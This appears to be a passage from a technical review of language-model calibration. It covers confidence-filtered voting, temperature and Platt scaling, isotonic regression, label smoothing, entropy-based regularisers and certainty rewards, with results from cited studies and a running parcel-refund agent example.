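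An average over a whole trace can hide a short breakdown, so Fu and colleagues average the score over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens. They rate the trace by its lowest window, by the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or by the score over its last 2,048 tokens. Sharp drops in the score often coincide with repeated words such as "wait" and "however". The method keeps the 10% or 90% of traces with the highest ratings and weights each remaining trace's vote by its rating.

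In the main experiments, each vote started from 512 traces. GPT-OSS-120B solved 91.8% of AIME 2025 problems with a single trace, 97.0% with majority voting and 99.9% when the vote was limited to the 10% of traces with the most confident endings. The contest has only 30 problems, so the filtered vote's gain over majority voting is less than one problem. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained more on another contest, HMMT 2025, where its score rose from 69.6% with majority voting to 83.9% with the filtered vote.

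The strict filter can also discard the right answer. Fu and colleagues rated each trace by its least confident window and kept the top 10%. This beat majority voting in 12 of 20 combinations of model and contest, by up to 9.4 points, and did worse in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points, for an average gain of 1.2 points. The losses came from problems where the most confident traces agreed on a wrong answer. Keeping 90% of traces was safer but gained only 0.2 points on average.

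Local scores also improve accuracy less than one would expect from the argument for them. Majority voting averaged 83.0% accuracy over 23 combinations of model and dataset. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest whole-trace confidence raised this to 83.9%. Ranking traces by their least confident window instead gave 84.4%, and ranking them by the confidence of their ending gave 84.5%. Weighting the votes without discarding any traces made almost no difference. Filtering by the first tenth of each trace reduced accuracy to 81.9%, presumably because openings mostly restate the problem.

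Software can also compute a local score before the trace is finished. In the online version, the model completes 16 traces for each question, and their lowest windows set a threshold. The software then stops any later trace as soon as its current window falls below the threshold, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With the strict threshold, this used 43% to 85% fewer tokens than a full vote of 512 traces, usually with similar or better accuracy. Accuracy fell most for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, from 82.5% to 78.1%.

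Much of the saving comes from stopping once the votes agree, which doesn't require token probabilities. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote used 200 million tokens. Stopping weak traces reduced this to 140 million, and adding the agreement rule reduced it to 66 million. Majority voting with the same agreement rule would have been a fairer baseline.

The benefit also seems to depend on having many traces. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf-style scores with 128 traces per question and found that they changed the majority vote only marginally, except when a filter kept only 10% of the traces, which left very few to vote. With 512 traces, the same filter leaves about 51.

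*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) raises the possibility that DeepConf's scores partly reflect trace length, since shorter traces are more often correct. Fu and colleagues compared their filters with majority voting, but not with keeping only the shortest traces.

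## Can temperature scaling repair the probabilities after training?

Temperature scaling adjusts a finished model's confidence without retraining it. A developer fits one number, the temperature, on decisions with known outcomes, then divides all later logits by it. This usually improves calibration on decisions like those used for the fit, but it can make calibration much worse on others.

### Fitting one number

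Guo and colleagues introduced the method for modern neural networks in 2017. It has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on, such as past parcel complaints with the right decision attached.
2. Run the model on them and store the logits of the allowed options.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest log-loss on the correct options.
4. Divide the option logits of every later decision by the same T before applying softmax.

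Suppose the held-out set contains 100 decisions between two options, and the model made each choice with a confidence of 0.99 and got 91 right.

| Temperature | Confidence | Log-loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.424 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.303 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.379 | 0.552 |

The best temperature is very close to 2, where the confidence matches the 91% accuracy. With two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) falls to about 0.91 (10 to 1). A confidence of 0.60 falls only to 0.55.

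*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the temperature that minimizes it. At that temperature, the log-loss equals the average entropy of the corrected probabilities, as it nearly does in the middle row. Cao and colleagues call this equality entropy calibration, though they apply it to long texts rather than decisions. The equality holds only on average. If the model's choices at 0.99 are right 91% of the time but those at 0.60 are right 60% of the time, no single temperature can calibrate both.

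Fitting the temperature T fails when the held-out set contains no errors, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence toward 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1, so that scaling can reduce confidence but never increase it.

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 pairings of network and dataset, mostly images with a few text collections. It lowered the ECE in 18 of them, for example from 0.165 to 0.013 for a large image classifier. They also tried giving each class its own temperature and got nearly equal values, which suggests that the networks were overconfident in much the same way across classes. Mattei and Loureiro trace the basic idea back to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter to test whether forecast probabilities vary too much or too little.

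Recent language models can need much larger corrections. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) built decision models by reading the logits of the answer letters in open chat models. Gemma 4 31B needed a temperature of 6.0 for questions with several options and 7.2 for yes/no questions, where it turns a raw 0.99 into 0.65. Scaling raised the model's score from 72.9 to 79.6 out of 100 on their benchmark, which weights accuracy and calibration equally. It did not change any of the model's choices, so the whole gain came from calibration. Qwen3.6-27B needed a temperature of only 1.38 for questions with several options, and its score rose by less than a point.

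Fine-tuning on labelled decisions lowered Gemma's temperatures to between 1.2 and 1.5. In one example, the fine-tuned model had to pick a team to help a customer who had paid twice for an order and wanted the money back. Its raw probabilities were 0.933 for billing, 0.066 for refunds and 0.001 for technical support. At a temperature of 1.52 they became 0.842, 0.148 and 0.010.

### Fitted temperature and sampling temperature

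Programmers set the sampling temperature by hand to control how varied the generated text is. A fitted temperature comes from labelled data and changes only the probability that the software reports. One application can use both, for example by sampling text at a temperature of 0.7 and dividing the logits by a fitted temperature of 6 when it reads a decision token.

Using a fitted temperature as the sampling temperature could ruin a model's text. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that most models produced valid outputs about as often as usual up to a sampling temperature of 1.5, but rarely beyond it. Gemma's fitted temperature of 6.0 is harmless when reading the probabilities of answer letters, but sampling prose at that temperature would produce nonsense. A programmer should also check whether an interface returns probabilities from before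 or after it applies the sampling temperature. If the interface has already divided the logits by 0.5, dividing them by a fitted temperature of 2 only restores the original values.

"Temperature scaling" can also refer to a method unrelated to calibration. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the term for drawing answers at several sampling temperatures, which solves more problems than sampling at one.

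A higher temperature always makes a single decision token less certain, but it can make a longer text more certain, because software applies the temperature to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which one first token leads to a near coin flip and the other to an almost certain continuation. There, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the entropy of the whole text slightly, from 1.077 to 1.067, because it makes the first token with the predictable continuation more likely.

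### Scaling the options or the whole vocabulary

The four steps above apply the temperature only to the logits of the allowed options. Applying it to the whole vocabulary and then reading off the probability of "A" gives a very different result, because a high temperature shifts probability to thousands of irrelevant tokens.

Geuter and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B puts 99.99% of its next-token probability on the available letters. Suppose there are two letters, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally, at one in a billion each. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 6 is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/6 and rescaling. Before rescaling, each of the other tokens has a value of about 0.032, so together they total about 3,160, while the two letters total less than 2. Rescaling therefore leaves the letters with less than 0.1% of the probability, down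 from 99.99%.

If the software scales the whole vocabulary and then renormalises over the allowed options, the result is the same as scaling the options alone, because the other tokens cancel out. However, fitting the temperature with log-loss over the whole vocabulary gives a different, usually lower, value, because that loss also penalises probability on tokens outside the allowed options.

A similar problem arises when an option has two tokens, such as "A" with and without a leading space. Suppose each has a probability of 0.3 and "B" has 0.4. Adding the two A probabilities before applying a temperature of 2 gives A a confidence of 0.55, while adding them afterward gives 0.63. Either order can work if the software uses the same one when fitting the temperature and when making later decisions.

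### What one temperature cannot change

As the first section noted, changing the temperature keeps two-option decisions in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. If the two logits differ by d, the confidence in the higher option is

1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

which rises with d at any T. In the example with 100 decisions, every decision had the same gap, so the nine errors still score 0.91, like the right answers. Thresholds gain only a clearer meaning. At a temperature of 2, acting above 0.75 on the corrected score selects the same cases as acting above 0.90 on the raw score.

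Temperature scaling also cannot lower the top option's probability below 1/K when there are K options. If a model is right on only 35% of some kind of yes/no decision, no temperature can bring its confidence down to 0.35, because the minimum is 0.5. Temperature scaling can't repair scores that an interface has rounded to 1.00 for one option and 0.00 for the rest either, because raising 1 or 0 to any positive power leaves it unchanged.

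### More flexible corrections

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, fits two numbers instead of one. For a yes/no question where z is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the corrected probability of "yes" is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Adding b corrects a general bias towards one answer. With a = 1 and b = −1, a "yes" at 0.73 falls to 0.50, and a "yes" below 0.73 becomes a "no". Matrix scaling extends this to many options by letting every logit influence every other. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all corrections that are linear in the logits, only temperature scaling never changes which option is most probable.

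Isotonic regression can fit a correction of any shape, as long as a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose equal numbers of held-out answers have raw scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99, and their accuracies are 60%, 75%, 70% and 90%. The middle two accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups, and the corrected scores are 0.60, 0.725, 0.725 and 0.90. Isotonic regression needs only a score and a right-or-wrong label for each held-out answer, so it also works for scores that don't come from one softmax, such as an average over many tokens. Merging loses some of the ranking because it creates ties.

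More flexible methods can do worse than temperature scaling when labeled data is scarce. On one image classifier, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.050, and matrix scaling raised it to 0.255. The dataset has 100 classes, so matrix scaling had to fit about 10,000 parameters on 5,000 held-out images.

Other methods choose a temperature for each input. The simplest version fits one temperature per question type, as Geuter and colleagues do. Mattei and Loureiro also describe methods in which a small neural network reads the input and outputs a temperature. Suppose two yes/no decisions both have a raw confidence of 0.95, and the network assigns a temperature of 1 to the routine case and 3 to the unusual one. The scores become 0.95 and 0.73. The chosen options stay the same, but the unusual case now ranks below the routine one, whereas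 a single temperature would have left them tied. Any improvement in ranking comes from what the network has learned about the inputs, so it needs enough labels to learn real patterns.

### A test on mathematics problems

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and a harder set, GSMHard. The models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a numerical answer.

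One confidence score averaged the token probabilities of the final number only, and another averaged those of the whole response. The whole-response score had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, its ECE was 0.053, compared with 0.166 for the final-number score. The final number mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, as other studies found for decision tokens, while small differences between right and wrong responses add up over the full response. On GSMHard, where this model got only 35% right, both scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.457 for the whole response and 0.622 for the final number.

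The table shows what happened when Ma, Schell and colleagues corrected the answer-only score with a fitted temperature (T) or with isotonic regression.

| Model | GSM8K: raw ECE | GSM8K: T | GSM8K: ECE with T | GSM8K: ECE, isotonic | GSMHard: raw ECE | GSMHard: T | GSMHard: ECE with T | GSMHard: ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.166 | 1.82 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.622 | 2.37 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
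| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.218 | 1.74 | 0.104 | 0.074 | 0.725 | 2.27 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.304 | 1.68 | 0.071 | 0.012 | 0.637 | 2.15 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.042 | 3.19 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.190 | 3.62 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.062 | 3.90 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.298 | 4.48 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

Across the three datasets, the fitted temperatures ranged from 1.67 to 4.48. Every model needed its highest temperature on GSMHard, and the Qwen models needed much higher temperatures than the others. Unlike in the image experiments, isotonic regression beat temperature scaling in all 15 combinations. These fits used 700 to 7,473 labelled problems and had only one score to correct, so overfitting was less of a risk.

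After isotonic regression, the answer-only score was about as well calibrated as the whole-response score (0.056 and 0.054 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K). Much of the whole-response score's advantage therefore came from its overall level, which recalibration can adjust in the answer-only score.

The corrected scores were also less useful than their ECE suggests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 70.1% of GSMHard, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 would produce a Brier score of 0.210. Neither correction of the answer-only score improved on that constant: the fitted temperature gave 0.210 and isotonic regression gave 0.217. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, isotonic regression did slightly better than a constant, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.145.

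They also applied Platt scaling to P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is true. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fit gave a = 0.53 and b = 0.48 on GSM8K, and a = 0.57 and b = −1.74 on the harder GSMHard. If a multiplies the log-odds and b is added to the result, a raw P(True) of 0.90 becomes about 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.38 on GSMHard. Asking the true-or-false question at the end of the original response, rather than in a new prompt, cut the extra text to process by 88% and gave an equal or lower ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations.

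Another score came from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens change over repeated runs. Without further correction, it had the lowest ECE of any score on GSMHard for every model. But the team had used 100 labelled examples to choose the dropout rate for each model and dataset, so this score, unlike the other raw scores, had already been tuned with labels. Raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased its ECE for Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 GSM8K examples from 0.159 to 0.510.

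For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labelled problems were enough to substantially reduce the ECE of the answer-only score on all three datasets. GSMHard needed the fewest labels because a random sample of hard problems contains many confident errors.

### When a correction makes another model worse

Ma, Schell and colleagues then fitted corrections on one model-dataset pair and applied them unchanged to another. The table gives the ECE of the answer-only score with a fitted temperature, where "Llama" is Llama-3.1-8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

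| Temperature fitted on | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.080 | 0.539 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| Llama, GSMHard | 0.379 | 0.091 | 0.062 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.295 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | 0.830 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.131 |

The model was overconfident on both easy and hard problems, so a correction fitted on the easy ones helped a little on the hard ones but was too weak. A correction fitted on hard problems more than doubled Llama's error on easy ones. Isotonic regression had the same problem and raised the ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355 for Llama and from 0.062 to 0.304 for Qwen.

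The worst results came from using Qwen's temperatures on Llama. Llama solved 82.4% of GSM8K, so an ECE of 0.824 means its corrected confidence was close to zero on nearly every answer. A temperature of 3.90 could not lower confidence that far in a choice between a few options. A numeric answer has no short list of options, so the temperature was probably applied to the whole vocabulary, which moved probability to other tokens. The apparent improvement in ECE on GSMHard, from 0.622 to 0.295, probably has the same cause. Llama got most of these problems wrong, so a confidence near zero was closer to its accuracy than its original average of about 0.97.

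The problem is milder on multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for four preference-tuned models, once on questions like those in the test and once on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions.

| Model | Uncorrected ECE | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
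| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two models, helped Mistral a little and worked almost perfectly for Olmo. Jin and colleagues conclude that a fitted temperature is specific to its dataset and that calibration should happen during training instead. Olmo is an exception, but a developer can't know in advance which models will be exceptions. Alpaca also differs from the test in both format and subject, so this transfer is harder than one between two sets of exam questions.

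A temperature fitted on broadly similar tasks can still make calibration worse. Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures on a varied set of held-out decisions and tested them on six public datasets. The average ECE fell from 0.109 to 0.096 for Qwen3.5-4B without fine-tuning but rose from 0.065 to 0.089 for Qwen3.6-27B. For their fine-tuned Qwen models, many fitted temperatures were below 1, and using them lowered the smaller model's benchmark score from 66.6 to 64.6. They now set any fitted temperature below 1 to 1.

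### What a correction needs in practice

To fit the temperature, a developer needs labelled outputs from the same model on the same task, with about the same share of hard cases as the system will see in use. A new model version, a different prompt or a longer list of options can change the logits, so after any of these changes the developer needs to refit the temperature or at least check it again on labelled cases. An agent that makes several kinds of decision should have a separate temperature for each kind, if there are enough labels.

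The number of errors in the sample matters more than the sample's size. Qwen3-8B-Thinking solved 97.2% of SVAMP, so a random sample of 50 of its answers contains 1.4 errors on average and has a 24% chance of containing none. If there are none, an unrestricted fit makes the model more confident. Ma, Schell and colleagues suggest sampling errors more heavily to save labels. This can work if the fit gives each error correspondingly less weight. Otherwise, the temperature will be fitted to a higher error rate than the system has in use.

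If the parcel agent issues refunds on its own above a confidence threshold and passes everything else to staff, the staff's decisions are easy labels to collect, but they cover only cases below the threshold. A temperature fitted on those cases may be too high for routine refunds, as the GSMHard correction was on GSM8K. The company would have to send staff a random share of the confident cases as well. It should also read the corrected probabilities before any later rule changes them. The serving code from Geuter and colleagues moves every yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer, so a calibrated 0.55 reaches the user as 0.801.

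## How are uncertainty signals used as regularisers during fine-tuning?

Temperature scaling corrects a finished model. A developer can also act earlier, by adding a term to the training objective that depends on how confident the model is. The added term is a regulariser, and the general form is

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss may be log-loss on example answers or, in reinforcement learning, the negative reward. The penalty comes from the model's own probabilities, and the weight λ sets its strength. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) call this uncertainty-aware training and say its main limitation is the scarcity of work on effective loss functions.

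Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and the entropy bonus flatten the model's predictions whether they are right or wrong. A reference-model penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. A few methods tie confidence to correctness, such as the loss by Yaldiz and colleagues, which raises the decision token's probability after right decisions and flattens the distribution after wrong ones. Some recent methods do the opposite of flattening and reward the model for being certain.

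Of the experiments below, only those on label smoothing in language models and on stated confidence measured calibration error. The others measured accuracy or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even where their authors use the word "calibration".

### Two ways to discourage certainty

When an example has one correct option, log-loss keeps falling as that option's probability approaches 1. Label smoothing changes the target. With K options and a smoothing rate β, the target is 1 − β + β/K for the correct option and β/K for each of the others. For two options and β = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss then splits into two parts:

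(1 − β) × (−ln p_correct) + β × KL(u‖p) + constant

Here u is the uniform distribution, which gives every option 1/K, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The confidence penalty leaves the target alone and subtracts the entropy of the prediction from the loss. Since KL(p‖u) = ln K − H(p), this gives

−ln p_correct − λH(p) = −ln p_correct + λ × KL(p‖u) + constant

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, point out that the two penalties differ only in the direction of the divergence. The direction matters most when the model is nearly certain, because KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero, while KL(p‖u) never exceeds ln K for K options.

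The effect on training shows in the slopes. For two options, label smoothing's penalty pushes down the top logit with a force of 0.30 when the top probability is 0.8, and 0.49 when it is 0.99. For the confidence penalty the forces are 0.22 and 0.05, so it mostly affects predictions of middling confidence. (Both need multiplying by the weight of the penalty.)

Now suppose the preferred of two options is right in a share a of similar cases. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives the confidence that a perfectly trained model would report. With label smoothing it is (1 − β)a + β/2. With the confidence penalty it is the p that solves

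a − p = λ p (1 − p) ln[p / (1 − p)]

| Share right | Label smoothing, β = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Both penalties would make an ideally trained model underconfident. They can still improve calibration because fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident, and the two errors offset each other. The right penalty weight therefore depends on how overconfident the model would be without the penalty.

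Pereyra and colleagues wanted better predictions rather than better probabilities. On a small language model of the time, label smoothing reduced perplexity on test text from 78.4 to 76.6, and the confidence penalty reduced it to 74.7. In machine translation, neither made a clear difference once the network also used dropout. They also tried a version of the confidence penalty that applies only to confident predictions, meaning those with entropy below a threshold. The network learned faster with this version in early tests, but the threshold was another number to tune.

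### Label smoothing in language models

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) applied label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 during supervised fine-tuning. They trained three open models on three instruction datasets and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the ECE on MMLU with and without smoothing.

| Instructions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
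|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

The ECE also fell in every comparison on two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. After Alpaca training, however, the HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model as well calibrated as the Zephyr comparison suggested, since Gemma's ECE was about 0.34 without smoothing.

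The reason smoothing works here is less clear. During fine-tuning, smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, so with 128,000 tokens each wrong token gets a target below one in a million. A model could meet these targets exactly by giving "A" 0.9 and "B", "C" and "D" almost nothing, and renormalising over the four letters would bring "A" back to nearly 1. The targets alone therefore don't force the model to be less certain among the letters. Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing keeps the network's internal features more varied, which earlier theorems link to better calibration on unfamiliar data.

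Smoothing did not help all models equally. Among Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the largest gained clearly and the smaller two much less. Huang and colleagues trace this to a limit on how certain a small model can be. If the top logit exceeds all the others by at most g, then with V tokens in the vocabulary its probability is at most

1 / [1 + (V − 1) × e^(−g)]

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a logit gap of 10 limits the top probability to 0.15, a gap of 15 to 0.96 and a gap of 20 to 0.9997. The largest possible gap grows with the width of the network, so a narrow network with a large vocabulary may be unable to become overconfident, which would leave smoothing with nothing to correct.

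Gemma-2-2B fits this account badly. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a fairly narrow network, yet it was the most overconfident model and gained the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's cap on the size of its logits. But a cap can only shrink the largest possible gap between logits, which makes certainty harder to reach according to their bound.

Smoothing also takes a lot of memory, because it needs the logit of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For 8,192 tokens of Gemma's output, standard code used 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that processes the logits in blocks and uses 1,164 megabytes.

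Lowering ECE may worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing made confidence worse at identifying wrong predictions across a range of large tasks and network designs. A training step moves each logit in proportion to its target minus its probability. Smoothing lowers the top option's target by β(1 − 1/K) if that option is correct, which holds its logit down, and raises the target from 0 to β/K if it is wrong, which holds its logit up. These changes bring the confidence of right and wrong predictions closer together.

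Huang and colleagues report several kinds of calibration error but no AUROC, so we can't tell from their tables whether this happened to their models. A company that uses the parcel agent's confidence to decide which refunds to check should measure both calibration error and AUROC before adopting smoothing.

### Weighting tokens by probability and entropy

Another approach leaves the targets alone and changes how much each token of the example answer counts:

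loss = −Σ w_t ln p_t

Ordinary fine-tuning sets every weight w_t to 1. Some methods instead base the weight on p_t, the probability the model gives the example's token, and others base it on the entropy at that position. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* that either signal alone misleads. A token can have low probability even though the model has made no mistake, as when the example uses "essentially" where "basically" would do as well. Entropy can also be high where there is nothing to learn, such as at a filler like "umm".

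Their method, RankTuner, compares two ranks. R is the place of the example's token when the model's candidates are sorted by probability. E[R] is the average rank of a token drawn from the model's own distribution, which is close to 1 when the model is certain and large when many words would fit. The weight is

w = 2^(f(E[R]) − f(R)), where f(x) = 1 / log₂(x + 1)

Suppose the example's token ranks fifth. The weight is 1.46 if the model was nearly certain of another token (E[R] = 1.1), but 0.90 if many words would fit (E[R] = 20). The same rank therefore counts as an error in the first case and as a difference in wording in the second.

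As a check, Yu's team inserted noise into the training text. The most heavily weighted tenth of tokens included 55% of the noise tokens under entropy weighting, 40% under probability weighting, and 26% under RankTuner.

The mathematics experiments, however, used a modified weight, which approximates the formula from p_t and the entropy and then multiplies the result by p_t. If a token has a probability of 0.02 and ranks fifth while the model puts 0.9 on another, the formula's weight is 1.77, but the final weight is only 0.035. A token the model already predicts with probability 0.9 gets about 0.91. In these runs, RankTuner therefore softened a scheme that mostly reinforces tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and did not concentrate training on the model's mistakes.

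Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 10,000 worked mathematics solutions. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B solved 33.1% of problems at the first attempt before training, 25.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.7% after RankTuner, which uses both token probability and entropy. TALR, the best method based on probability alone, reached 39.2%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TALR scored slightly higher than RankTuner, 37.5% against 37.3%. Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't require entropy.

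RankTuner also kept the model's entropy closer to its original level than the other weighting methods did, which may help when software samples many solutions. "Calibration" in the paper's title means judging a token's probability in light of the entropy. The entropy result is not evidence that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Entropy bonuses and reference-model penalties

In reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus plays the part of the confidence penalty. Developers add α times the entropy to the reward so that the model keeps trying different answers. They often also use the reference-model penalty, with a weight b. With expected reward r(y) and reference probabilities q(y), the best probabilities under both terms are

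p(y) proportional to q(y)^(b / (α + b)) × exp(r(y) / (α + b))

The bonus flattens the reference probabilities, as a temperature above 1 would, and weakens the effect of the reward. In the earlier parcel example, refunding was right 60% of the time and the reference model was calibrated. Training with b = 0.05 raised the probability of a refund to 0.99. Adding a bonus of α = 0.05 would lower it to 0.90, and α = 0.15 would lower it to 0.75. A bonus of about 0.49 would return it to 0.60. But the same bonus would give 0.84 for parcels where a refund is right 90% of the time, so no single setting calibrates the model for both kinds of parcel.

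Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested entropy bonuses on only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model gave right answers a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. After GRPO, both averages had risen and the gap had narrowed. A bonus with a weight of 0.001 reduced this effect and 0.002 reduced it further, while a weight of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made it worse. The team calls the effect miscalibration, but the gap concerns how well log-probability ranks right answers above wrong ones, not whether the model's probabilities match its accuracy.

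A fixed weight for the entropy bonus is hard to choose, because a large one makes entropy rise sharply and a small one has no effect. Jin, Gao and colleagues also used an adaptive version from earlier work. They measured the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training and set that value as a floor. When entropy was below the floor, the bonus applied and its weight rose slightly for the next step. When entropy was above it, the bonus switched off and the stored weight fell. Entropy then stayed near its starting value, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest ended higher than without the bonus. Entropy was still a poor guide to accuracy in general. Their correlation over the course of training ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test.

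Another weakness of the entropy bonus for decisions is that it averages entropy over every token of the response. A decision token that follows 1,000 tokens of reasoning gets only about a thousandth of the weight, so the bonus can keep the reasoning varied while the model still assigns a probability of 0.99 to its final answer letter.

A reference-model penalty can only preserve the calibration that the reference model has. Staying close to a calibrated pretrained model should limit the damage to calibration, but if the reference is already overconfident, as in the experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, the penalty preserves the overconfidence too.

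*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same penalty to agents that can search the web or run code. The training method also gives more weight to the least confident tokens of each turn in right answers, and a separate weight to the most confident tokens in wrong answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 46.8 under GRPO to 51.6 on four knowledge tests, while tool calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. The method also forces some attempts without tools and lowers the reward for needless calls, so these results don't isolate the effect of the token weights. They also don't cover calibration.

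### Rewarding certainty itself

Some researchers reverse these penalties and reward the model for being certain, without using correct answers, on the theory that a model tends to be surer when it is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists the main versions. One rewards low entropy at each token, which is the confidence penalty with its sign reversed. Another, called self-certainty, rewards a high KL(u‖p), the quantity that label smoothing keeps low. Others reward the probability of the whole response or the top token's lead over the second.

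He et al. conclude that all these rewards sharpen preferences the model already has. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time and one alternative 40% of the time on each of 100 questions. The favourite is right on 70 questions and the alternative on the other 30, so the model's average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. If training makes the model always give its favourite, accuracy rises to 70%, the same as a majority vote would have reached before training. But its confidence rises from 60% to 100%, and it now always gets wrong the 30 questions it used to get right in 40% of attempts.

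Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used low entropy as the only reward and improved the accuracy of Qwen, Mistral and Llama models on mathematics and science questions. However, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced the self-certainty reward under the name Intuitor, found low entropy much less stable. In one of its runs, a model rewarded for low entropy soon produced the same character whatever the prompt.

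How well these rewards work depends heavily on the starting model. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that they can match or beat rewards for correct answers early in training for models that have only been pretrained, but bring little improvement to instruction-tuned models. He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with every certainty-type reward they tried, and that the timing of the collapse depended more on the model's initial preferences than on the engineering. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

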